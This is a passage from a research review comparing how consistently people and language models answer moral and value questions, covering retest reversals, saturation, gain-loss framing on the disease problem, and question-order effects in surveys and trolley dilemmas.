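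Psychologists who study choice have proposed that people often have no stored preference to report and construct one while answering, by a method that depends on the question (reviewed in Slovic, *The Construction of Preference*, 1995). The classic evidence uses two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet when asked to pick one, yet put a higher price on the second.

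A simple version of the non-attitude account, in which a small group without moral opinions produces all the reversals, does not fit the dilemma data. If 28% of participants picked a side at random every time and the rest never changed their answers, the overall reversal rate would be 14%, as observed, but about 18% of participants would have reversed on at least three of the six dilemmas. Only about 5% did. If every participant instead had an independent 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, 40% would never reverse, 40% would reverse once, 16% twice and 4% more often. The actual figures were similar, at 46%, 33%, 16% and 5%, so instability was spread widely among participants. This is consistent with Converse's own account, in which different people can lack opinions on different questions.

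If answers change because of measurement error, an average over many questions on one subject should be more stable than any single answer. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found this in American panel surveys in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). With enough questions, people's positions on broad issues became almost as stable as their party loyalty. But averaging also cancels out chance variation in which considerations come to mind, so the result fits Zaller and Feldman's account as well. Freeder, Lenz and Turney revived part of Converse's view in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019). They found stable policy opinions mainly among people who knew which positions each party takes. Error from badly written questions should not depend so heavily on what the respondent knows.

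The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when the question changes. Random error has no consistent direction, so rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the group percentages. If people sample considerations or construct their answers, a wording that brings one consideration to mind will shift many of their answers in the same direction. Repeating an identical question cannot test this prediction, so experiments on framing and order are needed as well as retests.

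### How often models repeat themselves

A person asked again a week later may have reconsidered, but a model's answers to the same question in new conversations differ almost entirely because of sampling. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measured this variation in 28 models with 1,367 short scenarios. In about half, one act was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The others had no obvious answer, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers asked about each scenario in six ways, using three question styles and two orders of the options, and sampled each version five or ten times at a temperature of 1.

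They summarised the answers with entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the possible answers. For two options, where the model picks the first with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers. Scherrer and colleagues counted a model as certain if its average entropy was below 0.7, roughly an 80/20 split. This threshold is lenient by human standards, since two replies from a model with an 80/20 split differ 32% of the time, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed their answers 14% of the time. To reverse that rarely on a single question, a model has to give its favoured answer about 92% of the time, an entropy of 0.39.

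Most of the 28 models chose the sensible act in the easy scenarios and had no clear preference in the hard ones. GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had fairly clear preferences even in the hard scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues also measured whether a model's answers agreed across the six versions of the question. Some models gave nearly the same answer each time they saw one version, but a different answer when they saw another. Three small OpenAI models did this even in the easy scenarios. These models would have looked decisive if the researchers had used only one version.

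These models are now obsolete. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the values expressed by 21 other models, also now obsolete, were stable across conversations. In each test, a model first exchanged a few messages with a simulated user about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. It then answered an item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which scores ten values such as tradition, power and benevolence. These topics gave the model no reason to change its values, so its ranking of the ten should have stayed the same.

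The correlation between rankings after different topics was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model, and 0.47 for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. Kovač and colleagues compared these figures with two long-term studies of people, which found equivalent correlations of 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.59 between 20 and 28. They point out that this comparison favours the models, because the people had years to change, while the models had only a change of topic. A model that scores below the human figure is therefore less stable than people, but one that scores above it is not necessarily as stable as they are.

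The models did worse when they played characters such as Gandalf. Here the researchers checked whether the characters stayed in the same order on each value, for example whether one always scored above another on benevolence. The best correlation was 0.50, below the human figures of 0.57 and 0.66, even though the models had the easier test. For Mixtral playing fictional characters, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. Testing a persona in a short conversation can therefore overstate how consistent it is in a long one.

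### A comparison with 165 people

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models. Unlike Scherrer and colleagues, they also tested people, and they found that large models were at least as consistent as the participants. They used GPT-4 to help write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and gave some of the controversial American ones to 165 people. Of these, 81 answered several paraphrases of the same questions and 84 answered different questions on one topic.

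The inconsistency measure is 0 when a respondent's answers all agree and about 0.46 when answers to a two-option question conflict as much as possible. Across questions on the same topic, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3, a model from Meta, averaged 0.19. Llama 3 and the participants were also inconsistent on similar topics, such as euthanasia, and both were consistent on women's rights. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since a person can find euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

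The comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. Moore and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, but recorded only a yes or a no from each person. If a model's probability of yes falls from 55% to 45%, the measure barely changes. A person whose leaning shifts by the same amount may switch from yes to no, which counts as a complete reversal. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and when they used entropy instead, the gap between people and models shrank.

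Using probabilities also rewards indecision, because a model that put 50% on each option every time would score as perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why raw text predictors scored better than the assistants made from them. The raw version of Llama 3, for example, averaged 0.12.

The experiment also did not measure how often people or models would contradict themselves if asked an identical question again. The participants answered everything in one sitting, typically in under three minutes, and the researchers sent each prompt to the models once, at a temperature of 0. The results therefore concern only related questions and paraphrases. The 2025 review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* covers a broader set of such tests. It describes models as generally inclined to avoid harm and put fairness first, but cautions that these results do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

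### Saturation

A model's answers can also be too consistent to be informative. Saturation occurs when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the distribution shows little beyond which answer is most likely. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found saturation when testing whether question order affected the answers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The test used 18 pairs of questions, many from old American opinion polls. Kang read the model's probabilities for the two permitted answers and called a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% in over half of the measurements.

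By this definition, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated when Kang asked the model directly. For the eight pairs where it was possible, Kang then told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, and seven were saturated. The persona changed some answers drastically, but the new answers were nearly as certain as the old ones. For a few items, Kang also sampled 200 pairs of answers in each order at a temperature of 1, and the results matched the probabilities.

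A model this certain gives contradictory answers far less often than people asked the same question a week apart. But the answers depended heavily on how the options were labeled. For 13 of the pairs, the possible answers were labeled A and B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time. The swap substantially changed the results for eight of the 13, in some cases turning a near-certain answer into its opposite.

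The way a model computes probabilities explains how both can be true. The model gives each label a score, and the probability of the first label, relative to the second, is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%, and a difference of 15 gives one even closer to 100%. In both cases the model will almost always repeat its answer when asked again, so re-asking does not show which case a question belongs to. But if a change of label or wording lowers d by 8, the first probability drops to about 5%, which reverses the answer, while the second stays above 99.9%.

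GPT-4o showed the same pattern on Himmelreich's lever question, always answering yes under one prompt and seldom under another. A low retest reversal rate is therefore weak evidence of a settled view. A saturated model has almost no random error, so measurement error of the kind Achen described cannot explain why its answers change. When answers are stable under each labelling but differ between them, they look more like preferences constructed from the form of the question.

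Kang tested a single small model that had to answer in one token, without reasoning first, and warns against extending the result to other models. The cause is also uncertain. Post-training may favour committed answers, the model may favour certain labels regardless of what they stand for, or it may have strong preferences on some of the questions. Asking again in several formats would help to separate these explanations, since a strong preference should survive a change of labels.

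### People's self-agreement as a yardstick

How often people change their answers can be compared with how often a model does, and it can also set a realistic target for a model that predicts what a particular person will say. If people often contradict their earlier answers, it is unreasonable to expect a simulation to match those answers every time.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, applied this idea to 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours in a spoken interview with an AI system and then filled in surveys, including the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they answered the surveys again. The researchers then gave a model the person's interview and other survey answers and told it to answer as that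 person would. The ratio is

normalised accuracy = (share of the person's first answers that the simulation matches) ÷ (share of the person's first answers that the person repeats two weeks later).

The paper's first version, in 2024, reported a ratio of 0.85 for simulations built from interviews. A 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, separately reports the two shares used to calculate the ratio. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, and simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched 72.8%, a ratio of 0.92 (72.8 ÷ 79.5). Park and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It matched 75.2%, a ratio of 0.95.

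These ratios look close to perfect partly because predicting the most common answer for everyone, with no information about the individual, already matches 59.3% of responses, a ratio of 0.75. The Claude simulations gained 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between that baseline and a ratio of 1, or about two-thirds.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. If a person says yes to a question 90% of the time, their answers on two occasions agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always says yes matches them 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. A simulation can therefore match people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, simply by leaving out their random variation.

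Dividing by self-agreement is still useful when groups differ in stability. Participants' self-agreement differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent ideological groups, and so did the accuracy of the simulations based on interviews and surveys. Without the retest, the difference in accuracy could have looked like a political bias in the model. The 79.5% figure should not be used as a general measure of how stable value judgments are, because the survey also asks about people's work and background. Self-agreement also depends on the number of options. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants repeated their exact rating only 51% of the time, but they were choosing from seven points.

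The revision also contains an indirect measure of how consistently the simulations repeated their answers. On questions with ordered answers, simulated and real answers had a correlation of 0.64. Park and colleagues raised this to 0.74 with a standard correction, dividing it by the square root of the product of two reliabilities: the participants' retest correlation (0.76) and the simulations' correlation between runs. These figures imply a correlation between runs of roughly 0.98. The yes-or-no questions give about the same value, while the participants' retest correlation on those questions was 0.88.

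The simulated people therefore answered much more consistently than the people they represented. A researcher who surveyed them twice would conclude that public opinion hardly changes. The simulated people also varied less from one another than the real participants did, which is part of the reason they overstated effect sizes (Cohen's d) by a median factor of 4.9 in five psychology experiments.

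## Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss

Repeating a question shows how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), tests whether a change of wording shifts answers in one direction. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes. One group reads the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other reads the same outcomes described as deaths.

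| | Lives-saved version | Deaths version |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
| Share choosing the sure programme | 72% | 22% |

Each programme has the same outcome in both columns, because saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die. Both programmes also save 200 people on average. Yet most people choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

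Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) explains the switch by the starting point from which people judge an outcome. Readers who see "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while readers who see "die" tend to start from no deaths and count victims as losses. In both directions, each further life matters a little less than the one before. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives a version of the theory in which a gain of x has the value x^σ and a loss of x has the value −λx^σ. A σ below 1 produces the diminishing effect, and a λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. If σ is 0.8, saving 600 people is worth 2.4 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 80% as much as saving 200 for certain. In the deaths version, 600 deaths are 1.38 times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is 92%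 as bad as 400 certain deaths, and the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example leaves out.) λ multiplies both options in the deaths version, so it cannot affect the choice. The starting point and the diminishing effect would produce the switch even if people disliked losses no more than they liked gains.

### How large the effect is in people

The original 50-point net shift is much larger than what researchers usually find. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that tested both a positive and a negative wording of a moral scenario. The average effect across the between-subjects experiments was d = 0.50.

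A common way to convert percentages to d is to multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. In the original experiment, 72% of people chose the sure programme in one version and 22% in the other, which gives a d of about 1.2. An average d of 0.50 is equivalent to a change from 61% to 39%, or 22 percentage points.

Even that may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect. McDonald and colleagues saw signs of this in their data, including a cluster of results that only just reached statistical significance. They estimated the missing results by assuming that, without such bias, small studies would scatter evenly around the average. This added 93 hypothetical results and reduced d to 0.22, equivalent to a net shift of about 10 points. The correction goes too far if small studies found larger effects for another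 reason, such as using scenarios that produce stronger effects. The true average probably lies between the two figures.

The effect hardly depended on who took part or whether they did so online or in person. It was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other people, and 0.50 both online and in person. It was 0.51 in scenarios with lives at risk and 0.43 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of scenario mattered more. The effect was 0.55 (about 24 points) for the original disease problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios together. Variants of the disease problem with a different catastrophe or different numbers produced about the same effect as the original.

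Of the 243 effect sizes in that comparison, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from such variants. Only 36 came from other scenarios, and a rough calculation from the averages puts their effect near 0.3. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that the disease problem replicates, but weaker evidence about moral judgment in general. Some of the other scenarios were trolley cases worded as either saving or killing. These involve no gamble, so attitudes to risk cannot explain why people are more willing to act when the wording is about saving.

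In the within-subject experiments, where the same people answered both versions, d was 0.67. This figure is calculated differently from the between-subjects one, so it doesn't show that framing influenced these people more. The within-subject d is the average shift divided by the spread of individual shifts, whereas the between-subjects d is the average shift divided by the spread of answers. If people's two answers have a correlation of 0.72, which is plausible given the retest correlations for moral dilemmas, the same shift gives a between-subjects d of 0.50 and a within-subject d of 0.67.

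### Conflicting intuitions that do not change

Psychologists once grouped framing with priming, in which an incidental detail, such as holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk, was thought to change how people judged others. Both seemed to show that judgments are easily swayed. But other researchers failed to replicate many priming experiments in social psychology, while they did replicate framing experiments. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) argues that framing therefore needs a different explanation.

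Knobe suggests that people have several intuitions that are each stable but contradict one another. In the disease problem, the sure programme seems right to him in the first version and the gamble seems right in the second, but it also seems impossible to him that the right answer differs between them. He has all three intuitions at once, and knowing that they conflict does not make any of them go away. He compares this to a visual illusion, which looks the same even after the viewer learns that it is an illusion.

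If Knobe's account is right, a person who sees the same version twice should usually give the same answer, and each wording should still influence people after they are told that the versions are equivalent. A between-subjects experiment cannot test either prediction. People do reverse some of their answers when they see an identical dilemma again, but those reversals could have other causes, and Knobe's account could still explain the net shift between wordings. The account also fits saturated models, whose answers can be stable under each wording but contradict each other across wordings.

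### Whether the two descriptions are equivalent

Knobe assumes that the two versions describe the same choice. McDonald and colleagues cite several critics who question this, including Mandel, and Sher and McKenzie. The critics accept that 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, but doubt that readers get the same information from both descriptions.

One reason for doubt is that people often use a number as a minimum. Someone asked whether 200 guests will fit in a hall may answer that it has 200 seats and mean at least 200. In the lives-saved version, participants are told that the sure programme will save 200 people, but not what will happen to the other 400. If they take 200 to mean at least 200, the sure programme saves 200 or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average. If they likewise take the deaths version to mean that at least 400 will die, the sure programme saves 200 or fewer.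 People who want to save as many lives as possible should then choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most participants do.

A speaker's choice of words can also be evidence of their opinion. An official who says that a programme will save 200 people probably thinks well of it, and one who says that it will leave 400 dead probably doesn't. In ordinary conversation, a listener who knows nothing else about the programme would be sensible to take that opinion into account. In an experiment, the wording isn't evidence of anyone's opinion because the researcher assigned it at random, but the participants may not know that.

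If the first explanation is right, writing "exactly 200" and "exactly 400" should shrink the effect. If the second is right, that change should make no difference, but telling participants that a coin toss decided the wording should shrink the effect. The minimum reading is also unlikely to explain the trolley cases, where readers know in both versions who will live and who will die.

So a net shift on the disease problem does not by itself prove that anyone made a mistake. Participants may have understood the two versions differently and answered each one reasonably. Some may also have had no preference between two programmes that save the same number on average, and chosen based on the wording. The case for error is strongest when a person understands that the outcomes are identical, strictly prefers one programme, and still switches. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have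 to show case by case that the frames are not equivalent, and that when two frames are equivalent, an effect still reveals unreliable judgment. Both points are fair, but they don't establish how much of the average effect comes from frames that readers understood as equivalent.

### Models on the disease problem

In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), three early chatbots each switched programmes when a disease problem mentioned deaths instead of lives saved. An updated version of one of them, Google's Bard, was consistent when the researchers tested it that August. Suri and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 showed human-like decision heuristics. But Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) point out in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* that the framing task in Suri and colleagues' study described an attribute in positive or negative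 terms and did not offer a choice between a sure option and a gamble.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six newer models on four scenarios: an outbreak threatening 600 people, a fund of $600,000, a storm threatening 600 pieces of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In each, the sure option saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording, and the models answered each version 30 times, each time in a new conversation, at a temperature of 1.

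| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Net shift | Net shift after reading up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |

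All six models shifted in the same direction as people, and by more than the 24 points or so that is typical of later experiments with the disease problem. Four of them also exceeded the 50 points of the original experiment. The later experiments are a better baseline because they included many more people, although most of the scenarios in Chandramouli and Gernand's test, unlike the disease problem, did not involve lives.

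The same researchers tested 198 students. When they had read little or no extra information, the students chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a difference of 19 points before rounding. But the students always saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, worded as losses. Some of the difference may therefore come from the topics or the order, and Chandramouli and Gernand advise against comparing its size with the models' results.

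The last column of the table comes from a condition in which models could first read cards about features of the options, such as cost, reliability and worst case. The net shift fell sharply for most models, though it grew for GPT-4o-mini. The fall is weak evidence that information reduces sensitivity to wording, because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. Models had been choosing the gamble mainly under loss wording, so the cards may have reduced the shift simply by pushing them towards the sure option.

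For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the shift that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario described as "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the sure option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. The models may have learned the textbook result, or they may have responded to the mention of death. Without cards, the effect also appeared outside this famous problem. Every model still showed a net shift of at least 23 points when the only loss scenarios were the storm and the wildfire. The net shift without cards also varied across three wordings of the same scenarios, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

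*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, behaves differently when the prompt reveals which experiment it is in. When the prompt presented the disease problem as a routine task, the net shift was 2 points. When the prompt named the psychological effect under study, the model chose the sure option 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, a shift of 62 points. In a newly invented scenario about a logistics failure, the shift rose from 2 points to 79.

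Since the effect was larger in the new scenario, the model was probably not just repeating the published percentages. It may have learned what is supposed to happen in a framing experiment and reproduced it, or it may have treated the name of the effect as an instruction. When the prompt named the effect and also described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, the shift reversed, to 32 points in the opposite direction on the disease problem and 46 on the invented one. Bose used one model and one scenario of each kind, so the sizes may not generalise. But a researcher who mentions framing in the prompt could produce the effect they are looking for.

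The model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings of the routine version, so the 2-point shift doesn't show that it was indifferent to wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a similar case, a decision model called Jev that returns probabilities along with its choices. In one gain-or-loss task, all 1,000 of Jev's answers favoured the sure option, so a count of its choices would have shown no framing effect. Yet the loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 10.7 points, the opposite of the usual human pattern.

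### Reasoning models

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between pairs of money gambles. They found that models trained to reason were insensitive to whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, while conversational models were more sensitive to this than people.

Their loss versions, however, changed the outcomes as well as the wording. In one pair, the gain version offered a choice between winning $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of winning $5,000. The loss version replaced winning with losing, which can justify a different choice. Someone who maximises their average payoff should take the gamble in the gain version, where it wins $4,000 on average, and the certain loss in the loss version, where the gamble loses $4,000 on average.

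Ge and colleagues' consistency score takes this into account by giving full marks to respondents who switch, but it does so whichever direction they switch in. A person who takes the certain $3,500 and then gambles to avoid a certain loss, as prospect theory predicts, would score as perfectly consistent, while someone who always took the certain option would score zero. The finding that people were less sensitive than conversational models is therefore little evidence of how the two would compare on the disease problem.

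The reasoning models' choices closely followed the average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for the leading models. Choosing this way keeps wording from affecting the choice when one option has a higher average. In the disease problem the averages are equal, so a model that calculates them correctly must choose on some other basis, and wording may influence that choice.

Wording also affected reasoning models' practical advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. One version of each scenario gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the 40% chance of not getting it. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain on whether to go ahead. Their answers changed between versions in 32% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning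 models, changed their answers in 33% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23% and GPT-4o-mini in 63%.

Models switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. When an answer changed, the model was usually uncertain in one version and gave a verdict in the other, most often moving from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording. This is less alarming than a third of recommendations reversing, but a patient who hears "no" may still act differently from one who hears that the decision could go either way.

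In follow-up tests of three models, answers to the two wordings disagreed much more often than repeated answers to the same wording, so chance variation was not the main cause of the changed answers. Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form cut the share of changed answers in these tests from 34% to 7%. The models may have taken the loss wording as a sign that the user was worried. That would be a reasonable guess, but worry does not change the probability of success. Zhang and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people, so it is unclear whether a human adviser would have done better. All the models in these experiments are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and the size of the effect in those newer models is unknown.

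### Inconsistency behind an average, and people and models on the same texts

A model's average score on a test can hide this kind of inconsistency. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models legal, medical and financial questions that have correct answers, wording each one in many ways. Some wordings hinted at the right answer and others at a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same average accuracy, 58% and 59%, but Llama answered every wording correctly for 31% of the cases and Gemma for 14%. On yes-or-no questions, the models averaged between 52% and 61%, and none of them got every wording right for any case. This is not very surprising, because guessing would score about 50% and each case had more than 50 versions.

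*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) compares people and models directly by having both judge the same texts. To make the dataset, called WildFrame, the researchers took 1,000 clearly positive or negative sentences from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite tone to each. Five people and eleven models then judged whether each new text was positive or negative overall.

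Every model's judgments tended to change on the same texts as people's. Of the eleven models, GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlation with people, at 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. Even a model that perfectly imitated the average reader would have a correlation below 1, because a score based on five people is partly chance. Adding a positive clause to a negative sentence also swayed people and nearly all the models more than adding a negative clause to a positive sentence.

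Lior and colleagues call this a framing effect in a broad sense, but unlike in the disease problem, the second version contains a new fact. One of their examples describes a person who won the highest prize, then adds that they lost all their friends on the way. A reader can think less well of the event after learning this without being inconsistent. The task is also to judge the tone of a text, not what is right or which act is better. The correlations therefore show that models weigh mixed information somewhat as people do, not that they share people's inconsistencies.

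When GPT-5-mini disagreed with all five people, it tended to judge sentences with both positive and negative parts more negatively than they did. People treated "I love it! But it's too expensive" as praise with a minor complaint, while the model called it negative. When a sentence about childhood trauma ended by mentioning a chance for resilience and growth, people tended to accept the hopeful ending and the model did not.

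## Changing the order of questions and dilemmas

The answer to a question can change depending on which question came before it, even if the wording stays the same. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice-president, were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. According to Kang, 50% called Clinton honest when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's figure fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

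Each rating moved towards the other man's, which psychologists call assimilation. In a contrast effect, a judgment moves away from whatever came before. Schwarz and Bless produced both effects in *Scandals and the Public's Trust in Politicians* (1992). Participants who had just thought about politicians involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but trusted other individual politicians more. Schwarz and Bless explain that people include the disgraced politicians when they judge the whole group, but compare another politician with them when they judge that politician individually.

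An earlier question can also remind people of a rule of fairness. Schuman and Presser give an example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), from their 1980 repeat of a 1948 experiment. One question was whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. The other was whether a Communist country such as Russia should do the same for American reporters.

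| Share answering yes | When asked first | When asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Let Communist reporters into the United States | 55% | 75% |
| Let American reporters into a Communist country | 82% | 64% |

Respondents seem to have followed a norm of even-handedness, which makes it awkward to demand for one's own side what one has just refused the other. In the group asked about Communist reporters first, 55% supported access for them, and 64% then supported it for their own side's reporters. In the group asked in the opposite order, 82% supported access for their own side's reporters, and 75% then supported it for Communist reporters. The two figures within each group were less than 10 points apart, while the groups' first answers differed by 27 points. The norm only requires treating the two countries alike, so whether respondents tended to allow both sides' reporters or refuse both depended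 largely on which question came first.

An order effect is not always a mistake, since the first question may raise a consideration that respondents accept and would otherwise have missed. If this fully explained the effect, the groups that heard the questions in different orders should agree once everyone has heard both and been able to revise both answers.

### Switch and footbridge in sequence

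Petrinovich and O'Neill's 1996 paper compared "save" and "kill" wordings and also varied the order of dilemmas. According to Demaree-Cotton, they found that order affected only some trolley cases, such as the switch, and only when the earlier dilemmas were similar in content. She left their figures out of her calculations because their questions did not distinguish what participants thought was morally right from what they would choose to do.

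Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello asked directly about morality in 2008. Demaree-Cotton lists their results:

| Judgment | When its case came first | When it came after the other case |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley in the switch case is acceptable | 94% | 78% |
| Turning the trolley in the switch case is obligatory | 34% | 11% |
| Pushing the man in the footbridge case is acceptable | 48% | 46% |
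| Pushing the man in the footbridge case is obligatory | 7% | 3% |

People were less willing to approve of the switch after considering the footbridge case, but considering the switch case first hardly changed their view of the footbridge. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel found the same pattern in 2012 with five trolley cases. One group started with the act that people find most acceptable, and the other with the least acceptable. In the first group, 32% said the agent in the switch case should not turn the trolley, compared with 68% in the second. The second group also judged three other cases more harshly, by 28 to 40 percentage points, but for the footbridge the figures were 76% and 80%.

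Each order had only 25 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the 36-point shift on the switch runs from roughly 10 to 62 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. For the footbridge, the interval runs from about −19 to 27 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Lanteri and colleagues also found the asymmetry, which strengthens the evidence for it. About half of the participants in their experiment approved of the push, so the asymmetry can't be explained by footbridge judgments having no room to move.

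One explanation is that people can describe the switch case in two ways. Turning the trolley diverts a threat from five people, but it also kills one person to save five. After the footbridge case, the second description comes to mind more easily. In the footbridge case, the push saves the five by killing the man, so a favourable view of diverting threats gives people little reason to approve of it. Wiegmann and Waldmann proposed in 2014 that order affects cases whose causal structure is ambiguous in this way.

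Judgments of the loop case fit this explanation. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) gives a version where the trolley can be turned onto a side track that leads back to the five, so they survive only if it hits a bystander on that track and stops. The case resembles the switch case because someone redirects a trolley, and the footbridge case because a person's body stops it. Liao and colleagues found that 34% of participants disagreed that redirecting the trolley was permissible when the loop case followed the switch case, compared with 56% when it followed a case in which someone is moved into the trolley's path.

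Order might change how people weigh considerations without changing which considerations they accept. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that, whatever their final verdict, people would always agree that one person's death counts against an act and that saving five counts in its favour. Andow tested this with several kinds of framing, including order, and concluded that critics now have to show that judgments about what counts for or against an act are unreliable. But agreement was less universal than Stratton-Lake expected. In one experiment, about a quarter of participants did not agree that the bystander's death counted against acting. In another, 20% were inconsistent about whether saving the five counted in favour of acting when the act was turning the trolley and when it was pushing someone in front of it.

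### Philosophers as an expert baseline

Professional philosophers know these dilemmas and have often defended positions on them, so they might give the same verdict in any order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by comparing philosophers with other academics and with people outside academia. The table gives some of their results, as Demaree-Cotton reports them. Each cell shows the shares who agreed in each order, and an asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

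| Judgment, and which cases came first | Non-academics | Other academics | Philosophers | Ethics PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking oxygen and not giving it are morally equal (taking / not giving) | 21% / 37% | 18% / 34% | 17% / 29% | 20% / 29%* |
| Taking a vest and not giving it are morally equal (taking / not giving) | 44% / 33% | 42% / 23% | 38% / 25% | 38% / 17% |
| In general, killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect (side effect / means) | 46% / 53% | 51% / 55%* | 62% / 46% | 59% / 40%* |

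In the first two rows, order affected philosophers about as much as the other groups. The ethics PhDs moved 21 points on the vest dilemma, more than any other group.

The third row is harder to explain by saying that people simply learn from the earlier case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the general principle after the individual cases, so everyone had seen the same ones by then. Philosophers' support for the principle still differed by 16 points depending on the order of the cases. Non-academics' support differed by only 7 points, in the opposite direction. The philosophers may have made their principle fit the verdicts they had just given, which would make their views more coherent but no less dependent on order. The shift among ethics PhDs was 19 points but not statistically significant, probably because there were few of them.

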